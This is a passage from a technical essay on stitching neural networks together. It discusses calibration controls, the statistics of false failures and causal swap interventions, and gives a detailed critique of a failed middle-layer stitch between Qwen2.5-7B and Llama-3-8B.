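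They first tried the idea on copies of one image network that differed in their starting weights and the order of their training data. Linear maps were only moderately good at predicting one copy's intermediate activations from another's. But the values just before each layer's nonlinear function were close to linearly related. The nonlinear function was *softplus*, a smooth version of ReLU, which can be inverted. This led to the transform

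$$T(z)=s\big(A\,s^{-1}(z)+c\big),\qquad s(u)=\log(1+e^{u}),$$

which undoes the function, applies an affine map, and applies the function again.

This transform predicted activations much better than a linear map. A seven-layer network trained on a million examples did not do substantially better than the transform, and it was worse at telling different layers apart. A very strict method that matches individual units did poorly at both tasks because it failed to recognise even the same layer in two copies. A family can therefore be too narrow to detect similarity or too flexible to detect difference, and the calibration pairs show where each problem begins.

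Thobani and colleagues measured how well activations could be predicted, not how well a receiver performed with them. Their results still suggest stitching before a nonlinear function as well as after it, which is an easy precaution. Ordinary ReLU can't be inverted, so stitching before it is the only way to use the earlier activations exactly.

To calibrate a stitch, researchers would test families of maps on pairs of models that differ only in their random seed, keep the narrowest family that performs as well as any wider one, and check that it doesn't join layers known to differ. They would then fix the family before stitching the test pair. A failure could no longer come from a family too narrow for ordinary variation between runs, but it could still come from a harmless difference that the calibration pairs lacked, such as architecture. Thobani and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit,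 which is that variation between seeds may not resemble variation between real brains. The best family also depends on the data, and on human brain scans it was ordinary linear regression.

### How many controls, and what counts as failure

Suppose 20 positive controls all succeed. If the true false-failure rate were q, the probability of this result would be (1 − q)²⁰. That probability falls to 5% when

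$$q=1-0.05^{1/20}\approx 0.14,$$

so the 95% upper bound on the false-failure rate is about 14%. With 60 successes and no failures, the bound is about 5%. A single failure among 20 raises it to about 22%.

In the earlier example, half of the pairs differed and 95% of those failed to stitch. A failed pair would then be 87% likely to differ if the false-failure rate were 14%, and 95% likely if it were 5%. Going from 87% to 95% takes three times as many controls.

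These bounds assume that the controls are independent. Five networks give 20 ordered pairs, but each network appears in eight of them, so one unusual network could affect all eight. Twenty pairs with no networks in common would need 40 networks. Fifty restarts with the same two networks still count as one pair.

Rai and Ganguly's statistics show how much the independence of comparisons can matter. ParT's later layers did better than Lund-ParT's in all ten of their comparisons across depths and directions. If the comparisons were independent and there were no real difference, all ten would favor the same model only about 0.2% of the time. But the comparisons shared the same networks, so Rai and Ganguly combined them into one score for each of their five seeds. This gave a p-value of 0.062, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

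The controls also have to be comparable to the test pair. Sixty successful self-stitches bound the failure rate for self-stitches, but not for stitches between two language models with different widths and vocabularies. Planted maps are easy to repeat, but sixty successes with them bound the failure rate only for planted maps of that kind.

Researchers need to set the margin for failure before they run the controls. If they wait and set it just above the worst of 20 controls, they will find no false failures however bad the procedure is, so the 14% bound doesn't apply. They still have a weaker guarantee. A new pair of the same kind is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 21, so its chance of being the worst is 1 in 21, or about 5%.

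The choice of metric can matter as much as the margin. When Rai and Ganguly stitched ParT into Lund-ParT after the first block, background rejection fell by more than half. The stitch would still have passed a 5% margin on AUROC, which was 97.7% of the intact receiver's value.

The measured penalty also needs an interval, which is usually narrower when both networks are tested on the same inputs. When Mai and colleagues stitched SigLIP2 into DINOv2 after layer 22, the stitched network got 163 images right that DINOv2's self-stitch got wrong, and it missed 126 that the self-stitch got right. The stitched network therefore scored higher by 37 of 1,612 images, or 2.3 points, with a standard error of about 1.05 points. Treating the scores as coming from separate test sets would give a standard error of about 1.6 points. A stitch should count as failed only if the whole interval lies beyond the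 margin. If the interval includes the margin, the result is undecided.

### What causal interventions add

A stitch replaces the receiver's whole activation, so it can fail because one part is wrong even if the networks share everything else. A causal intervention can test a single variable while leaving the rest unchanged. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) extends the interchange interventions described earlier from one network to two.

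The method learns a map for each network, Q_f for the source and Q_g for the receiver, that puts the variable of interest in its own set of coordinates. If both layers have the same width and D is the matrix that keeps only those coordinates, the intervention is

$$h_{\text{new}}=Q_g^{-1}\Big[(I-D)\,Q_g h_g + D\,Q_f h_f\Big].$$

h_f and h_g are the two networks' activations, usually for different inputs. The variable comes from the source, and everything else comes from the receiver.

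In one of Grant's tasks, a network reads a number of object tokens and must then produce the same number of response tokens. Suppose the source has read three objects and the receiver five. If they share a way of representing the count, the receiver should produce three responses after the swap. Training and testing include swaps within each network and in both directions between them, and the reported score comes from the worst direction.

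This is a stricter test than a stitch. For two small recurrent networks, stitching worked almost perfectly with a rank-2 map, while the interventions needed about four dimensions. Grant explains that a stitch can draw on parts of the source's activation that don't affect the source's own behaviour, and needs only one workable activation for each response.

The method also detected a difference that was known in advance. Earlier work had found that recurrent networks carry the count forward, while small transformers recompute it from the earlier tokens at every step. Changing a transformer's activation at one step should therefore have a different effect from changing a recurrent network's. The interventions gave this pair a low score, while two measures that only compare activations suggested greater similarity. The intervention score is closer to evidence about procedure than a stitching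 score is, because it depends on how each network uses the count.

After a failed stitch, the swaps can help locate the problem. If swapping the count works within each network and between them, the networks share the count, and the stitch failed because of something else in the activation. If the swap works within each network but not between them, they probably represent or use the count differently. If it fails even within one network, the count has not been located there, so the comparison can't show whether the networks share it.

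A failed swap can also be a false failure. Grant used only rotations with an overall scaling factor, which can't correct for one network stretching a direction more than the other does. Training may not find a good map even if one exists. Grant also notes that the method may leave some irrelevant activity in the swapped coordinates. Swaps therefore need the same positive controls as stitches.

### What each pattern of results permits

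The table gives the strongest conclusion each pattern supports. It assumes that researchers fixed the margin and the metric in advance. From the third row on, it also assumes that self-stitches, planted maps and seed pairs succeed. The conclusions apply only to the layers, families and data tested, and none of them is enough on its own to show that the models use different algorithms.

| Pattern of results | Permitted conclusion |
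|---|---|
| A self-stitch or planted map fails | The procedure is unreliable here, and the failed stitch says nothing about the pair |
| Seed pairs fail about as badly as the test pair | The test does not show that the pair differs more than two runs of one recipe |
| Another objective or starting point gives a good stitch | A good map exists, and the first failure was a search gap |
| Another pair of layers gives a good stitch, but an untrained source does not | The first pair of layers did not correspond |
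| The stitch works in one direction only | The networks are not interchangeable at these layers, and either may be ahead, better or more informative |
| A slightly wider family works, but not with an untrained source | The first family was too narrow, and the source has usable information in another format |
| A wider family works, and an untrained source works equally well | The wider family says nothing about the pair, and the original failure remains unexplained |
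| Every stitch fails, but a probe finds the variable the receiver needs | The source has the variable, but no tested map made its activation usable by the receiver |
| Every stitch fails, and the probe finds the variable only in the receiver | The source probably lacks the variable or holds it in a form that is hard to read |
| Swaps of a variable work within each network but not between them | The networks probably represent or use that variable differently, unless the maps were too limited |

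## A failed stitch between two language models, examined

Gorbett and Jana (2026) tried to join two language models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3-8B, in *Secure Linear Alignment of Large Language Models* (titled *Ventriloquist LLMs* in its newer version). They fitted affine maps to about 1.55 million pairs of token activations by ridge regression, which is direct matching by formula with a small penalty on large weights. They then scored the joined models on 100 four-option exam questions from the MMLU benchmark.

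Accuracy was 0% a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the models. At the last layer, it was 70% in one direction and 58% in the other. One block earlier, it was 67% in one direction and 0% in the other.

Gorbett and Jana conclude that the models become compatible only at a late stage, and that this compatibility is not evidence of shared reasoning. Their results support the second claim well. A stitch after the last layer uses only the receiver's output head, the linear layer that scores each token in the vocabulary, so the source has done all the reasoning. In another of their tests, Qwen got 68% through the output head of Gemma3-270M, a tiny model that gets only 22% by itself.

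The first claim needs the zeros to mean that the middle layers are incompatible, which is much harder to establish.

### A score below chance

A network that picked letters at random on four-option questions would get about 25% right, and so would one that always answered "A". The probability of missing all 100 questions by picking at random is about 3 × 10⁻¹³, so the joined models can't have been guessing and must have produced hardly any usable answer letters.

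In their MMLU tests, Gorbett and Jana let the model generate text and stop it when a valid letter appears. Suppose a damaged model gives the word "the" a probability of 90%, the correct letter 0.4% and each of the other letters 0.1%. It writes "the" and gets no credit, although it ranks the right answer above the wrong ones. A score of 0% shows that the output broke down, but not how much information about the answer the network retained. Comparing the probabilities of the four letters would be a more sensitive test.

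The last-layer scores have standard errors of almost five points, so 70% and 67% are practically the same. Another table in the paper gives 68% for Qwen into Llama and 48% for Llama into Qwen. If the higher score in the layer sweep also came from the stitch with Qwen as the source, both last-layer stitches scored exactly the same as their intact source models, 70% for Qwen and 58% for Llama.

### Where the mapped activation goes

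In their main text-generation experiments, Gorbett and Jana pass the mapped activation straight to the receiver's frozen output head. They don't state whether the layer sweep does the same or runs the receiver's remaining blocks first. Their code would show which, and they say they will release it on publication.

If the receiver's blocks after the join still run, the sweep is a set of ordinary stitches. If they don't run, a join at half depth skips half of the receiver, and even the receiver's own activations might fail at that point.

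Kotama and colleagues ran that comparison on Pythia, one of the two models they stitched. They stopped Pythia early, sent its activations straight to its own final normalization and head, and scored it on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions with mostly four options. These accuracies follow from their figures:

| Pythia blocks run before the head | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5 | 26.8% |
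| 9 | 29.7% |
| 17 | 40.6% |
| 25 | 57.5% |
| 32 (all) | 65.3% |

Pythia did little better than chance with about a quarter of its blocks, even without a second model. If Gorbett and Jana skipped the remaining blocks, that is enough to explain their zero at a quarter depth. Skipping blocks is a harder way to explain the zero at three quarters, where Pythia still got 57.5%. However, Kotama and colleagues counted the most likely of the given options as the model's answer, which is more forgiving than requiring the model to write a letter, and other models may need a larger share of their blocks than Pythia does to reach an answer.

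Skipping blocks can affect the result more than switching models. Pythia's activations after 17 blocks gave 40.6% when they went straight to Pythia's own head, but 57.5% when an affine map passed them to the remaining 15 blocks of RWKV, the recurrent model in the same study.

A third possibility is that the regression predicted the receiver's final activation from the source's middle one. *Jump to Conclusions* (2023) reports that such learned linear maps, within a single model, give more accurate predictions from the hidden layers of GPT-2 and BERT. A failure would then mean that the regression found no affine map that could stand in for all the missing computation. The test would not compare the two models' middle layers.

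### A residual of machine epsilon

Gorbett and Jana also report a residual at the level of machine epsilon, the rounding error of computer arithmetic. If this residual were the error of the fit, the maps would reproduce the receiver's activations perfectly. With Qwen as the source, the map uses 3,584 weights and one offset to fit 1.55 million targets for each output number, so an exact fit is possible only if the receiver's activations are an affine function of the source's.

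If the receiver's remaining blocks ran, an exact fit at a middle layer would also contradict the zeros. Those blocks would receive their normal activations, so the joined model would answer like the intact receiver. The map can't have achieved an exact fit by memorising noise, because it had over 400 training pairs for each parameter of an output.

The reported residual probably measures something else. If the rows of X are source activations and the rows of Y are receiver activations, ridge regression finds the matrix W that solves

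$$(X^\top X+\lambda I)\,W=X^\top Y,$$

where λ sets the penalty on large weights. Any accurate solver satisfies this equation up to rounding error, however badly XW fits Y. For example, let a single input take the values 1 and 2, with targets 1 and 0, and set λ to zero. The equation becomes 5w = 1, and w = 0.2 solves it exactly. But the predictions are 0.2 and 0.4, so they miss the targets by 0.8 and 0.4. A residual of machine epsilon would then show only that the solver worked.

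The appendix supports this reading. For a different pair, Olmo-3-7B into Llama-3-8B, the test loss of the fit levels off at about 0.86, far from zero. The training loss is higher, rising from 1.41 to 1.54 as the training set grows from 1,000 to 6,000 samples. Gorbett and Jana interpret the diverging curves as overfitting, but overfitting would make the training loss lower than the test loss, and a training loss that rises with more data is a sign that overfitting is shrinking. The higher training loss suggests that the two data sets differ or that the two losses are on different scales.

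### Explanations that spare the last layer

A rival explanation for the zeros must also be consistent with the good results at the last layer, which came from the same models and fitting method.

*Direct matching* passes this test if the remaining blocks run, because a join at a middle layer leaves many blocks that can amplify the fitting error, while a join at the last layer leaves none. Without a second objective, such as final-feature matching, the sweep can't rule out a good affine map.

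The restriction to linear maps doesn't explain the failure either. Theory predicts a nearly affine relation at the last layer when two models' log-probabilities agree closely, but it doesn't predict one at the middle layers. From RWKV to Pythia, Kotama and colleagues got 34.8% accuracy with an affine map after 17 blocks and 48.6% with their nonlinear stitching layer. The maps also differed in training objective and data, so the nonlinearity may not account for the whole gain. From Pythia to RWKV, both kinds of map got 57.5%. Using a linear map can evidently lower accuracy a lot, but it didn't lower it to zero in these stitches.

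Different tokenizers cause problems both in fitting the map and in running the stitched network. Suppose one model splits 1789 into "178" and "9", while the other splits it into single digits. Gorbett and Jana pair each token of one model with the first token of the other that ends at the same character or later. This pairs "1" with "178". If the single-digit model is the source, it has processed only the 1 at that point, so no map can supply the 7 and the 8.

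The remaining blocks also receive four positions where they would normally receive two. This second problem disappears at the last layer, because each prediction there needs only one mapped vector. Tokenizer mismatch could therefore do more damage to a stitch in the middle layers than to one at the last layer.

Gorbett and Jana measured the mismatch between tokenizers by the share of tokens that agree, position by position, when both models process the same text. Across 23 pairs of larger models joined at the last layer, this share correlated at 0.898 with the quality of the generated text, as rated by two other language models. But token agreement can't fully explain quality, even for these pairs. The share is the same in both directions, yet stitching Mistral-Nemo into Qwen2.5-14B scored 4.13 out of 10 and the reverse scored only 1.86. Although their tokenizers match completely, stitching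 Llama-3.2-1B into Llama-3-8B scored 1.83, probably because the source model was too small.

The tokenizers of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B agree on 92.5% of tokens. The remaining mismatch varies from question to question, so we would expect it to spoil some of the 100 answers, not all of them. Single-letter answering also seems to work despite much worse mismatches. The tokenizers of Qwen and Gemma models agree on only about 23% of tokens, but Qwen still got its 68% through Gemma's head.

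Using fixed layer pairs could produce a zero if the chosen layers do different jobs, but evidence from other language models suggests a smaller effect. *KLAS* (2026) compares two ways of joining Llama 3.2 1B to Llama 3.2 3B. One picks the join by counting layers, and the other looks for layers with similar next-token predictions. On a measure of how closely generated answers match the reference answers, the second method scored 0.593 against 0.576 for the smaller joined models and 0.645 against 0.631 for the larger ones. Kotama and colleagues found that an affine map could predict almost any layer of one model from almost any layer of the other to some degree, explaining 62–94% of the variance in the data used for fitting. The layer with the same number was the best match in only 3 of 32 cases. Neither study joined Qwen to Llama, but both make it less likely that every wrong choice of layer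 causes a total collapse.

*Very large activations* would fit the depth pattern particularly well. The huge first-token values that Sun and colleagues traced in Llama and Qwen models persist through the middle layers but are gone by the end. A map that gets those values wrong could make every middle-layer stitch fail without affecting the last layer. Such errors might also explain the one-sided result just before the last layer, if one model cancels its huge values later than the other. This is speculation, because Gorbett and Jana do not report activation sizes.

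These explanations can also combine. For example, small errors from mismatched tokens may do little harm until the remaining blocks amplify them.

### Middle-layer stitches that work

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) joined language models at intermediate layers with affine maps and ran the receiver's remaining layers. They stitched pairs of different sizes within the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma-2 families and measured the cross-entropy of next-token prediction on general web text:

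| Source → receiver | Intact receiver | Stitched | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M → Pythia-160M | 3.14 | 3.99 | 27% |
| Pythia-160M → Pythia-70M | 3.60 | 4.21 | 17% |
| GPT-2 small → GPT-2 medium | 2.77 | 3.08 | 11% |
| GPT-2 medium → GPT-2 small | 3.07 | 3.35 | 9% |
| Gemma-2 2B → Gemma-2 9B | 2.36 | 3.28 | 39% |
| Gemma-2 9B → Gemma-2 2B | 2.52 | 2.73 | 8% |

Chen and colleagues describe the stitched models' predictions as close to those of the intact ones. That is fair for GPT-2 but generous for the stitch from the small Gemma into the large one, where a 0.92 increase in loss multiplies the perplexity by about 2.5. Missing information doesn't explain the increase, since the small Gemma's own later layers reach a loss of 2.52 from the same activations. Chen and colleagues attribute it to differences in how the two models use their activation spaces, which a linear map can't fully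 correct. Still, none of the six stitches collapsed, whether they were near the middle or, as with the Gemma models, about three quarters of the way through.

Chen and colleagues also used direct matching with affine maps, so those two features alone don't make a middle-layer stitch fail. Most other conditions were easier than in Gorbett and Jana's sweep. Each pair of models shared a tokenizer and a training corpus. Chen and colleagues chose the receiver's layer by its similarity to the source's, and the best match wasn't always at the same relative depth. For example, they joined layer 6 of 12 in GPT-2 small to layer 10 of 24 in GPT-2 medium. They trained the maps in both directions together, with an objective that favored maps that undid each other. They also left special tokens out of the fit, and suspect that this is why some later experiments with chat-formatted prompts went less well.

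They named stitches between families as future work. Kotama and colleagues reported one in September 2026, between RWKV and Pythia, and it is the closest available comparison for the failed sweep:

| | Gorbett and Jana | Chen and colleagues | Kotama and colleagues, affine maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families | different | same | different |
| Tokenizers | 92.5% agreement | identical | identical |
| Layer pairs | fixed | most similar layers | same layer number |
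| Remaining blocks | unclear | run | run |
| Score | generated answer letter | loss on every token | likeliest option |
| Result near the middle | 0% in both directions | loss 9–27% higher | 57.5% and 34.8%, with chance at about 25% |

The successful stitch from Pythia, a transformer, into RWKV, a recurrent network, is evidence that models from different families can be joined in the middle, even when they mix information between tokens in quite different ways. But Kotama and colleagues chose their pair to make joining easy. The models have the same width, depth and tokenizer, and their base versions were trained on the same corpus.

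Their results also show how much the fitting data can matter. When Pythia fed RWKV after five blocks, the nonlinear stitching layer, trained only on instruction data, gave a perplexity of 45.0 on Wikipedia articles. An affine map refitted on Wikipedia text gave 21.7, compared with 11.3 for the intact RWKV. So at least some of the failure on Wikipedia text described earlier came from how they had fitted the stitch.

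### What the zeros support, and three further runs

The zeros show only that these regression maps, in this pipeline, did not get either model to produce correct answer letters from the other's middle activations. Another affine map might still work, and the receiver's middle layers may not have been tested at all. We would learn much more from three further runs.

The easiest check is to run each model's own activations through the same code at the same depths, without a map. If the remaining blocks run correctly, Llama and Qwen should score their usual 58% and 70%. If they score close to zero, the pipeline fails even with a single model, and the sweep is not evidence about how Qwen and Llama differ.

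The next run would repeat the sweep on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, keeping the remaining blocks running and comparing the four letters by probability. The two tokenizers match completely, and this pair had the best text quality of the last-layer stitches, at 4.68. If its middle layers also scored near chance, the method would be the most likely cause of the original failure. If they stitched well, the failure would more likely come from the tokenizers or from a real difference between the model families.

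The last run would test Qwen and Llama again under the conditions most likely to succeed. It would start from the regression map, continue with final-feature matching, and use only texts that both tokenizers split the same way. The receiver would also get its own activation at the first token. One good stitch would show that the zeros did not mean incompatible middle layers, provided an untrained source failed under the same conditions. If this run failed while the two Qwen models stitched well, a difference between Qwen and Llama at the tested layers would become a serious explanation, though the difference could still be in format rather than reasoning.
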